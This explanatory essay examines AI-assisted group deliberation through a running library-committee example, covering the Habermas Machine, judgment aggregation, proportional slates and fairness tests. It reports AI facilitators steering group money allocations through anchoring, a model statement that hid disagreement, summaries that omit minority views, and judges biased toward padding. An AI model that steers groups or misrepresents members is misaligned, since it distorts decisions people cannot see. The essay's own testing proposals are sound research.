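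It is less clear that the AI caused the convergence, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator had written the more popular statement. The effect may come from meeting people separately and then proposing a common text, whether an AI or a human does it.

To measure how much the statements reflected the minority's opinions, the researchers converted opinions and statements into numbers and placed them on a line from "no" to "yes". The minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which puts the statement 36% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's.

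The members' own views moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Dissenters thus gained influence over the text but lost some of their supporters. People may give way more easily once a text has acknowledged their reasons, or dissenters may take a statement beginning with "we" as a sign of where the group is heading. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, which favours the first explanation. But they were strangers, with no chair who could affect their jobs. The junior member of the library committee has more reason to read a draft as a signal to conform.

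Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people who resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. These people discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and agreement rose much as before. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, grew from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, but these sessions had none, and the machine can't check facts. If the budget papers gave the wrong savings and all seven library members believed them, the machine would write a clear and popular statement that repeated the error.

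### The 2026 reassessment and later use

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues ask how fair each part of the machine is. The counting is the easiest part to defend because anyone can inspect the rule. The predictions are harder to defend because they may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words, and a wrong prediction counts as a wrong vote. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

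Drafting is probably the weakest part. The only safeguard in 2024 was a ban on identical drafts, so nothing ensured that the 16 drafts covered the range of opinions. Blair and Larson go further, arguing that leaving the drafting to a language model gives it a new form of control over the agenda, since members can only choose among the texts it wrote. Even a fair count can't select a position that appears in none of the drafts.

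Larger groups also risk producing short, bland statements. To avoid this, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form a hundred tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then look for agreement among tables and finally among clusters of tables. People could check the statement at each level. They call for testing this approach, and leave open whether people would take part in good faith if a real decision depended on the result.

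There is still little evidence from outside DeepMind. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), noted that only the machine's designers had used it, in their own experiments. HABERMOLT, the website where AI representatives deliberate for their users, also aims to produce a single group statement and had hosted 140 deliberations by May 2026. Low and colleagues used ten of these to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best at both reflecting the participants' views and giving a policymaker something to act on. The choice between S1 and S2 involves the same trade-off. But AI representatives supplied the opinions and two language models judged the results, so the comparison doesn't test whether people accept the statements.

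A committee has good reason not to let simulated members replace real ones at that stage. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. In two follow-up checks that reduced differences in how the study measured people and agents, the AI groups still reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. Their consensus also didn't indicate whether a group had the right answer. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings rather than simulating a conversation, so it may not share this bias. Members also vote on its finalist statements, and a committee shouldn't drop that step to save time.

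### Does a search for agreement hide conflict?

The strongest criticism of the machine concerns its aim. Habermas distanced himself from it in April 2025, according to a newspaper report summarised in the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). He thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and objected to what looked like promotional use of his name. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service.

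Palomo Hernández explains the misunderstanding in most detail. The machine's designers credit Habermas with the view that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks only that people enter a discussion open to agreement, since otherwise they are trying to impose their will. A discussion that ends in disagreement can still succeed by testing the arguments and making the decision more legitimate. Any result must also stay open to challenge. The machine, by contrast, is considered a failure if it produces no agreement.

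Others share parts of this criticism. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) accepts that AI can help people deliberate but doubts that a tool for generating consensus is the right kind of help, partly because of the kind of agreement it produces. A commentary in Communications of the ACM calls the statistics sound but the underlying idea of deliberation too simple. Oleart and Palomo Hernández's *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025) objects to treating political conflict as a problem for technology to solve.

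In one example from the 2022 system, which Bakker and colleagues picked at random, the model wrote a statement that hid the group's disagreement from readers. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, mainly to reduce pollution and deaths. Another wanted some limits in built-up areas lowered, and the third was mostly content with the current limits. The model's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then called for stricter enforcement and for teaching people about the effects of fast driving, including pollution. Two of the three had wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement left out that demand and kept only one of the arguments for it. This is a single case from an old model.

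The designers reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. In the 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, as "a form of 'settled disagreement'", without agreeing with everything in it. The 2026 paper adds that a statement could say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which would clarify what the group still has to vote on or negotiate. The library committee's statement might read: "We agree that closing a branch would not close next year's gap by itself. We disagree about whether residents should pay more to avoid a closure." All seven members could endorse both sentences without hiding their disagreement.

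This shows that the machine doesn't have to hide conflict, but not that it won't. Its training rewards statements that members endorse, and a member may endorse a statement because they agree with its recommendation or only because they accept it as an accurate account of a divided group. The score is the same in both cases, so if a statement that hides the conflict is as popular as one that reports it, the procedure doesn't favour the one that reports it.

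*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that every draft of a group's statement include at least one minority critique and a line naming the remaining conflicts of values. Members could also trace each phrase to the contributions behind it and challenge phrases that misrepresent them. The proposal is a blueprint for testing, so nobody yet knows whether people would like such statements less, or whether the line about values would become a formality.

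Palomo Hernández's other main objection, which applies even if the statement is honest, is that members never have to answer one another. They write twice and judge drafts twice, always alone, and if they change their minds, they do so in response to a text that software selected for its predicted popularity. The machine's defenders can reply that critiques contain reasons and that people converged only when they had a mediator, but Shao's AI groups show that convergence isn't evidence of good reasoning. The objection is strongest where the machine replaces discussion, for instance among thousands of strangers, and much weaker for a committee that has already argued face to face and now needs a text.

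### Drafting with seven people

The library committee can therefore keep only the useful parts of the procedure. It doesn't need predicted rankings, because seven people can read and rank five drafts themselves. It should first discuss the options and vote on them. Every draft should then state the result of that vote, so that choosing the wording doesn't become a second vote on the closure. That would rule out S2, which recommends nothing.

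The AI can write at least one draft from the viewpoint of each camp, and any member can add another, so that one model's habits don't limit the members' choices. The members rank the drafts, and the clerk counts the rankings by the Schulze method. Everyone then writes a short critique of the winner, the AI revises it once, and the members choose between the two versions. The critiques are worth the extra quarter of an hour because, in the 2024 experiments, they made the statements more popular and increased the minority's weight.

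Before the letter goes out, each member should answer two questions separately: "Does this letter fairly describe what we agree and disagree about?" and "Do you support what it recommends?" Seven members might say yes to the first and five to the second. The letter can report both numbers, and the two who oppose the closure can confirm that the letter is fair without appearing to support the closure.

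## Reporting disagreement and minority views

A letter to the council can get every count right and still mislead the council about what the committee thinks. Suppose the library committee discusses two claims before it writes: that the branch is underused, and that underused branches should close. Anyone who accepts both must also accept that this branch should close. The members judge the claims like this:

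| Members | The branch is underused | Underused branches should close | This branch should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who rank the closure first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two who rank shorter hours first | Yes | No | No |
| Two who rank the levy first | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–2 | Yes, 5–2 | No, 4–3 |

An AI might summarise this as "Most members think that the branch is underused and that underused branches should close." Both halves are true, but a council officer who reads it will conclude that most members want the branch closed. Only three members hold both views, and no member has contradicted themselves.

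The last column doesn't show the vote on the three options. A closure can win that vote even though four members think this branch should stay open, because the two members who rank the levy first would still rather close a branch than shorten hours everywhere. That makes it more important for the letter to explain what the members disagree about.

### Why no counting rule fixes this

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think there was a breach, but only one thinks both. The court would find the defendant liable if it voted on the two premises separately, but not if it voted directly on liability. In another example, three workers consider giving up a pay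 rise to buy a safety device. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they could bear the loss of pay. But each worker rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the plan.

List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. A procedure that counts all members equally and decides every statement in the same way, based only on who accepts that statement, cannot turn every set of consistent individual judgments into group judgments that are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

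A different split among seven members shows why. Suppose three accept both claims, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second, and two accept neither. Four members accept that the branch is underused, four accept that underused branches should close, and four deny that both claims are true. The procedure receives the same count for each statement, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group denies each claim yet holds that both are true. Requiring five votes would leave the group with no position on any of them.

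In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proved that the difficulty goes away if the members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The library committee can't line up like that. If the members who accept the first claim stand on the left and those who accept the second stand on the right, the three who want the closure end up in the middle, with opponents on both sides.

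A group therefore has to decide by its votes on the premises or by its vote on the conclusion. A promotions board that must justify its decisions by published criteria has reason to choose the premises. Groups can also reason from the conclusion back to the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* notes that the theory doesn't need a distinction between the two, so members who are sure that the closure is wrong could treat that as a reason to doubt one of the two claims. The committee should choose the method itself, preferably before anyone knows how members will vote.

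The AI's job is to report the premises and the conclusion separately and to say how they fit together:

> Five of us think the branch is underused, and five think underused branches should close. Only three think both, so most of us do not think this branch should close. Of the four who oppose closing it, two doubt that it is underused. The other two accept that it is, but think a branch can be worth keeping even if few people use it.

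This version also shows the council what might change the result. If a new visitor count convinced the two doubters, five members would support the closure, but no count would persuade the other two.

### What summaries leave out

Even a summary that gets the logic right may leave out people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this with DeliberationBank, a set of opinions and ratings from Americans on ten questions, such as how to change tipping and whether the government should provide basic health insurance. For each question, 300 people wrote an opinion, and five models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary on several measures, including how well it represented their view. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by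 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

They defined a minority in two ways. For two of the questions, they asked 1,000 new participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who said yes. They also used software to pick out roughly the tenth of opinions whose content was most unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. Minority opinions scored lower under both definitions:

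| Who counted as the minority | Question | How much lower the minority scored |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| People who said their view was unusual | How AI has changed your life | About 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Opinions with unusual content | How AI has changed your life | 0.04 |
| Opinions with unusual content | All ten questions | 0.036 |
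| Opinions picked at random, for comparison | All ten questions | 0.001 |

The average gap of 0.036, equivalent to about 0.3 points on the five-point rating scale, is small but very consistent.

A committee usually uses "minority" to mean the people on the less common side of a question, and neither definition matches that. Fewer than a tenth of the people who met either definition met both. One person who felt in the minority was unsure about tariffs, as many others were. Another person argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, which hardly anyone else said, but didn't feel in the minority. Someone who says what few others say is more like the library committee member who knew about the lease penalty than the losing side of a vote.

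Some of the gap may also come from the scoring. The small model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's, though the best general-purpose model's correlation was lower, at about 0.20. The small model may miss an unusual opinion that a summary does include. Some omissions are also reasonable. For example, a summary of 1,000 opinions can probably leave out that one participant uses AI to help ferment kombucha.

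### Whether newer models do better

The average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, which ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5, so greater capability evidently did little to close it. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from late 2026, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper from September, still treats the faithful representation of minorities as an unsolved problem.

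*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It simulated lawmakers from six Swiss parties and had them write short joint statements on 12 national votes. The statements generally covered more of the range of views within a party than the party's own press releases did. But the simulated lawmakers were also the judges, and press releases are easy to beat on this measure because parties write them to look united.

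Instructions may matter more than the model. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separated working out what a group thinks from writing it down. They tested this on film reviews, in three steps:

1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked the plot, the script, the pacing and so on.
2. A fixed formula finds the overall set of verdicts that disagrees as little as possible with all the critics taken together.
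3. A model puts those verdicts into words, without seeing the reviews.

They compared this with a detailed prompt that asked a model to combine the reviews while writing. Another model scored how clearly each summary showed disagreement, from 1 to 10:

| Model that wrote the summary | Combining while writing | Combining before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
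| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method greatly improved the weak models' results, but GPT-5 did better without it. Today's models are stronger, so a committee could probably get a decent account of its disagreements by explicitly asking for one, which is safer than relying on a default summary.

The formula in the second step could also mislead a committee. Suppose it counts how many of the three statements (the two claims about the branch and the conclusion) each member disagrees with the group on, then adds up the counts. If the group accepts all three statements, the three supporters of the closure differ on none and the other four members differ on two each, for a total of 8. Accepting only one of the two claims gives 10, and rejecting everything gives 13. Because 8 is the lowest total, the formula would report that the committee wants to close the branch, which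 four of its seven members reject. The committee should still record positions before writing, and count members rather than words so that talkative people don't fill the summary. But the AI should report those counts without merging them into a compromise.

### Several statements instead of one

Another approach is to give up on a single text. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe how to sum up many opinions in a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict each other, with each one speaking for a similar number of people. A language model answers two kinds of query:

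- A **discriminative query** asks how well a given statement would capture a given person's view.
- A **generative query** asks for a new statement that a certain number of people in a group would like as much as possible.

With n people and k statements, the procedure works as follows:

1. Ask for the statement that would best suit n/k of the people, whoever they turn out to be. The query judges a statement by the least satisfied of those n/k people.
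2. Add the statement to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k people it suits best, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with everybody else until the slate has k statements.

If the model answered every query perfectly, the slate would satisfy *balanced justified representation*. This means that the software can divide the people as evenly as possible among the statements so that no group of at least n/k people would all rate the same other statement at some level θ or higher while all rating their assigned statements below θ. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody in the group has thought of.

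Real models make mistakes, so Fish and colleagues tested the queries separately. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It wrote good statements for groups of people who already had similar views but was poor at finding those groups, so the researchers used ordinary clustering software for that.

In the pilot, 100 Americans described their views on abortion, and the procedure produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only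 one felt less than "well" represented.

Simply asking GPT-4o for five representative statements worked almost as well, with 78 people in the top two categories. The procedure's advantage was clearer in how many people shared a complaint. Fish and colleagues compared the two slates and found at most five people with a shared complaint about theirs and nine with one about GPT-4o's, both below the 20 needed to break the guarantee. Comparing two slates can't reveal every possible complaint, so for important decisions the researchers suggest also letting participants vote on each other's statements and adopting the slate only if none of those statements exposes a broken guarantee.

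### Who can claim a statement

The more statements a slate has, the smaller a minority can be and still be guaranteed one. With four statements, the library committee's threshold is 7/4 = 1.75, so two members who share a view can claim a statement. With three statements, the threshold is 7/3 = 2.33, so three members are needed.

With four statements, each of the three camps can claim one place, but no camp has a right to the fourth. Under a stronger guarantee in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), a group needs twice the threshold, or 3.5 members, to claim two places, and the closure has only three supporters. The procedure by Fish and colleagues would assign two members to each of three statements and one to the fourth. If that one member is the third supporter of the closure, half of the slate will favour closing a branch, although only 43% of the members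 do. The AI should therefore print the number of supporters next to each statement.

If the report has three statements, the supporters of the closure still have a claim, but neither pair has one of its own. Together, the pairs could claim a statement that all four members accept, such as "A levy would be better than closing a branch." The report might then omit shorter hours, although two members rank them first.

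The threshold of n/k, called the *Hare quota*, is itself open to debate. *Justified Representation* (2025) considers replacing it with the *Droop quota*, which requires more than n/(k + 1) people. For a slate of three that is more than 1.75, so two members would be enough after all. Whoever sets the quota or the length of the slate can decide whether a minority has to appear, so the committee should settle both before it knows who holds which view.

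### Sharing out words

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. A group that makes up a third of the people controls a third of the words, and can use them for one detailed statement or several short ones. If the library committee had 140 words, each member would get 20, so the supporters of the closure would have 60 and each of the other camps 40. Nobody would need to choose between three statements and four.

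Boehmer and colleagues also worked out how the model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If its predictions of people's ratings can be off by one point either way, members of a large group might miss out on a statement they would rate up to two points higher. If its drafts attract only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group may need to be twice as large to be guaranteed a place.

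They built this into a system called PROSE, again with GPT-4o, and tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o then predicted how people would rate the statement that represented them on a scale from 1 to 6. The average predicted rating was between 3.39 and 3.87 for PROSE and between 2.54 and 3.28 for four simpler methods. No participant ever saw the statements. The researchers used a different prompt for scoring than the one inside PROSE, and the two sets of predictions had a fairly low correlation. That makes the test more independent, but it also suggests that at least one of the prompts doesn't predict people's views very well.

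In a committee of seven, each member can simply say which statement represents them.

### Choosing a format

A group can record its disagreement in at least four ways, and the best one depends on what the reader has to do with it:

| Format | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One text with a dissent | A group that must recommend one action | The dissent shrinks to a polite sentence |
| Majority and minority reports | A choice between two worked-out plans, which someone else will make | Three or more camps have to squeeze into two |
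| A proportional slate | A consultation with many people, before anyone decides | Readers get no recommendation, and very small groups disappear |
| A map of disagreements | A dispute that more evidence or negotiation could narrow | Readers can't tell how many people hold each view unless it includes counts |

The council needs one recommendation from the library committee, so a single text with a dissent is the best choice. The members who disagree should write or approve their own paragraph, with whatever protection of their identity the committee has agreed on. Blending their dissent into the main text isn't enough, because readers may not be able to identify it. In the experiments with the Habermas Machine, the minority's opinions had more than proportional weight in the revised statements, but a reader couldn't have told which sentences came from whom. The AI can check the draft for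 omissions. Zaghouani suggests comparing each clause with the members' contributions and flagging any cluster of opinions whose closest clause has a similarity score below 0.7. That threshold is provisional, and he recommends adjusting it to people's judgments.

Separate majority and minority reports would suit the committee if only two plans were left, such as a closure with a small levy or no closure with a larger levy, because each side could argue its case in full. With three camps, though, the members who rank shorter hours first would have to sign a report that argues for a different plan.

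A proportional slate makes more sense if the council asks thousands of residents for their opinions before the committee meets. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared ways of picking a few opinions from a large consultation. It used Americans' answers to questions about protests, and focused on two questions on which five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of people with none they agreed with. Picking the most popular opinions did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse, because the popular ones tended to please the same people. Rules based on proportional representation left out far fewer people, especially when the list had only two or three places. Favouring opinions with support across political groups left out a number in between. The results were similar with data from an online citizens'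 assembly in Britain.

A map of disagreements lists each disputed claim, who accepts it and what would settle it. It is most useful while the committee can still act on the disagreements. In the branch closure case, it would show that two members doubt the branch is underused and two reject the rule about underused branches. The committee could then discuss the rule and ask for a visitor count to address the doubt. If the committee runs out of time, it can include a short version of the map in its letter to explain the dissent.

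### When the minority is wrong

One objection is that proportional reporting gives space to views that don't deserve it. Suppose two members keep insisting that a closure would save $260,000 next year, although the committee's table now shows $180,000. They could claim one of the four statements in a slate for the $260,000 figure, and a reader might think the experts are divided.

Proportional reporting reflects the balance of opinion in a group better than giving both sides equal space. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone but make the group look evenly split. Under a proportional word limit, the nine get 90% of the text.

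That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a false claim is still false when it takes up 10% of a report. A proportional share shows how many people hold a view, not whether the view is right, and a majority can be just as mistaken. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) argues that discussion, among people or AI agents, can beat a simple majority vote when the members who are right persuade a majority that is wrong, but they can't do that if they withhold their dissent. A report that dropped every view the majority considered ill-founded would deny its readers the same chance of correction.

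A proportional report can also leave out someone who is right, because one member of seven isn't guaranteed a place in a slate of fewer than seven statements. The lease penalty, which only one member knew about, might have gone unreported. Hafid and colleagues note that the rules they tested can likewise omit an opinion that is new but very unpopular.

The committee can deal with both problems by treating facts and values differently. The space given to a value should depend on how many members hold it, since no document can show that keeping every branch open matters more than keeping taxes low. The report should include any factual claim that could affect the decision, however few members make it, with the evidence next to it. The two members' statement might then read: "Two members expect a closure to save $260,000 next year. The committee's table shows a saving of $180,000 after the lease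 penalty, lost rent and moving costs."

Checking members' claims gives the AI some power over whose claims look weak, so that power needs limits. The AI should check every camp's claims in the same way, cite a document that all seven members can read, and let the members concerned reply in a sentence of their own. If there is no such document, it should say so and leave the claim as it is.

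## Testing whether the AI treats members fairly

If the library committee's AI misquotes a member, that member can correct it. Members will find it much harder to notice that the AI has changed their decision, because they never see what they would have decided without it. To detect such a change, someone has to compare the decisions of groups that have an AI with those of groups that don't.

### Dividing $7,200 between charities

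Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison with real money in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In two experiments, groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. The experiments had 879 participants, counting a few people who took part twice.

Each group went through three rounds, each with three of the charities. Members first divided a budget privately, then talked by text chat for five minutes and divided it again. The more closely a group's members agreed at the end, the more their choice counted towards the real donation.

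The first experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on a split, and each of the 68 groups spent one round with each model.

The second experiment had 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round without an AI and one with a facilitator that summarised members' views. In the remaining round, the facilitator stepped in when it noticed a problem, such as a member staying silent or the group agreeing without giving reasons. It usually did so by asking a question. These are the averages:

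| | No AI | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the talk (0 to 100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after the talk | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no AI | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

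Agreement rose by 7 to 9 points in all three conditions, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants still tended to prefer the rounds with an AI. When explaining why, they mentioned inclusion 196 times, more often than any other reason. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, even though the questioning AI had decided 251 times to invite a quiet member to speak.

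That label may be a little strong. Members didn't rate themselves as more heard in the rounds with an AI, so the only evidence that they felt more included is their written comments. The number of messages is also a crude measure of inclusion, since a member who says little may still make the deciding point. Córdova and colleagues found a similar pattern in their hiring experiment. The shared AI reminded about three in five members to contribute, and the inequality in how much members wrote stayed about the same, but the groups made better decisions. One participant said the AI "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did."

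The AI changed where the money went. Three charities shared each budget, so a typical share was a third, and a loss of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of that. In the first experiment, Gemini seemed to push money towards an animal welfare charity, but the comparison groups without an AI came from the second experiment.

### How repeating a proposal can move a group

Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI shifted the money by repeating what members had said. People choosing a number tend to pick one closer to a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. If one member proposes an unusual split and the AI restates it in a tidy summary, the others may start to treat it as the proposal under discussion.

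In one of the published chats, a group had to divide its budget between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had chosen 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. The AI mentioned the second split in five messages and asked members one by one whether they accepted it. They did, so the orphans got nothing. The AI had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, so it wasn't openly taking sides.

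In another chat, GPT-5 mini introduced the anchors itself. It posted three ready-made splits before any member had named a number, and two of the three members later answered by picking one of them.

The library committee could run into the same problem if it discusses shorter hours. If one member casually suggests closing every branch at noon and the AI writes, "We have a proposal to close at noon," the others may start bargaining for a later time from there, although most of them had a much smaller cut in mind. It would be safer for the AI to ask every member for a closing time first, then show all seven together.

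Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the experiments didn't test it. Parisi and colleagues read transcripts and looked at which words the AI used most, but they never varied whether it repeated members' numbers. Anchoring would help explain why some of the largest shifts affected charities on which groups differed most. It doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money, because an unusual proposal can be high or low. A follow-up could randomly assign the AI to repeat every number members propose, only their reasons, or neither.

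### How far to trust the charity results

The result on agreement is weak evidence that AI facilitators can't help groups agree. Half of the groups without an AI reached the maximum score, which left little room for improvement. The members also had the same information, little reason to disagree and only five minutes to talk. An AI could do more good or more harm in a committee that has been arguing about a closure for weeks.

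The shifts in money came out of an exploratory analysis, which Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned the size of the study around. With nine charities and two styles of facilitator, there were 18 comparisons to make. If the AI had no effect at all and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%.

That alone doesn't explain away the result for the Global Fund for Women. A strict correction for 18 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.003, and both of the fund's shifts had p-values below 0.001. However, three people who have just agreed on a split aren't independent observations, so if the analysis counted them separately, it overstated the certainty. The comparison also used the allocations made after the talk, so chance differences in what groups wanted beforehand may have contributed to the result. The finding needs a replication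 in which the researchers name the charity in advance.

### Why user ratings are a poor guide for training

The first experiment shows what a developer might get by training a facilitator on participants' preferences:

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the AI per round | 226 | 539 | 579 |
| Words from all three members together | 122 | 116 | 100 |
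| Messages from all three members together | 12.4 | 10.3 | 10.9 |

Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini, which wrote about five times as much as the members put together. They liked Haiku least, although members sent the most messages in its rounds. Training an AI on these preferences would probably make it wordier and leave people less room to talk. Three models are too few to show that people like facilitators *because* they write a lot, and some participants complained about the length and the interruptions.

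A bigger problem is that members' ratings can't reveal steering, because members see only their own discussion. They can judge whether the AI interrupted them, but they can't know that similar groups without it gave more to a certain charity. Parisi and colleagues therefore warn against making users' preference for facilitators the main reason to deploy them, and add that this preference may partly reflect novelty.

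Training on the group's outcome instead of on ratings would help only if developers choose the right outcome. If they reward agreement, the AI learns to press for it, and may press hardest on whoever gives in most easily. It seems better to use ratings for things members can judge, such as clarity and timing, and to require the AI to pass a separate test for steering before anyone uses it.

### Six tests

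The library committee can run five useful tests on stored discussions, without any new meetings. The sixth needs many groups of people. In each test, the tester changes one thing and checks whether the AI's output changes in a way it shouldn't:

| Test | What stays the same | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names and titles of the chair and the junior member | Every word of their arguments | How many of each text's points reach the summary | The same points do better under the chair's name |
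| Shuffle the order of the statements | Their wording and authors | Points left out or misreported, by position | Members in certain positions lose out |
| Pad one member's text to three times its length without adding a point | Everyone else's text | That member's share of the summary, and how strongly it states their view | The padded member gains |
| Remove one member | The other six members' texts | Which points disappear from the summary | Nothing changes, although that member made a point nobody else did |
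| Reword the question | The discussion and the permitted options | Which options and arguments the summary covers | An option shrinks or vanishes |
| Compare with groups that have no AI | The task, papers, time and voting rule | Decisions, and how each member's ranking changed | Groups with the AI lean one way, and members' reasons don't explain it |

The tester should use the same model version, settings and instructions throughout, and run the committee's whole procedure for equalising the input, because a bias may enter before the AI writes the summary. The tester should first have the AI summarise the unchanged discussion several times, because summaries vary from run to run and a change counts only if it is larger than that variation.

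Only statements that members wrote independently can be shuffled, since a reply makes no sense before the remark it answers. The evidence on whether order affects summaries is mixed. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties better than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, however, reports no meaningful effect of order when models summarised short written opinions. A committee's discussion could resemble either, so the committee should test its AI on material like its own.

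Cunningham and colleagues also tried telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but this didn't remove the biases. Summarising each speech separately before combining them reduced the effect of order in every model, but the differences between languages and parties remained. This supports storing and restating each member's contributions separately, as the library committee's procedure does.

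Their work also shows why a tester should count omissions and misreporting separately. Common automatic measures compare the wording or meaning of a summary with the source as a whole, so they can give a high score to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support, or one that leaves out a speaker because somebody else said something similar.

Padding matters because length may sway a model more than the debates between AI agents suggested. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a model answered questions after reading five other models' opinions. One of the five argued for a wrong answer, and the model answering the questions became less accurate as that argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Longer arguments may also contain more reasons, so this isn't a pure test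 of padding.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer by adding filler to answers that models then compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 preferred the longer versions. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, but both leaned towards the longer versions with two more elaborate prompts. These models are old, but the result suggests that a committee should repeat the padding test whenever it changes the model or the AI's instructions.

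When the tester removes a member, how much the summary changes should depend on what that member contributed. Without the member who knew about the lease, the $45,000 penalty should disappear from the summary. Removing someone who only agreed with others should change little beyond the number of supporters. The tester can also alter a fact and check that the summary changes to match, for example by making the penalty $60,000 in one run and $30,000 in another. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) uses altered facts to find omissions automatically. With three altered versions of each fact instead of one, its score for telling omitted facts from included ones rose from 0.809 to 0.825, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small, but the result also depended less on which alteration the researchers used.

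The rewording test needs two questions that allow the same options, such as "How should the committee close the budget gap?" and "What should the committee recommend about next year's budget gap?" In a third run, the tester can ask the chair's original question, "Which service do we cut?", and the AI passes if its summary still reports what members said about a levy.

A single committee can't do the last test properly, because it needs too many groups. Parisi and colleagues planned their second experiment with the formula

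G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d².

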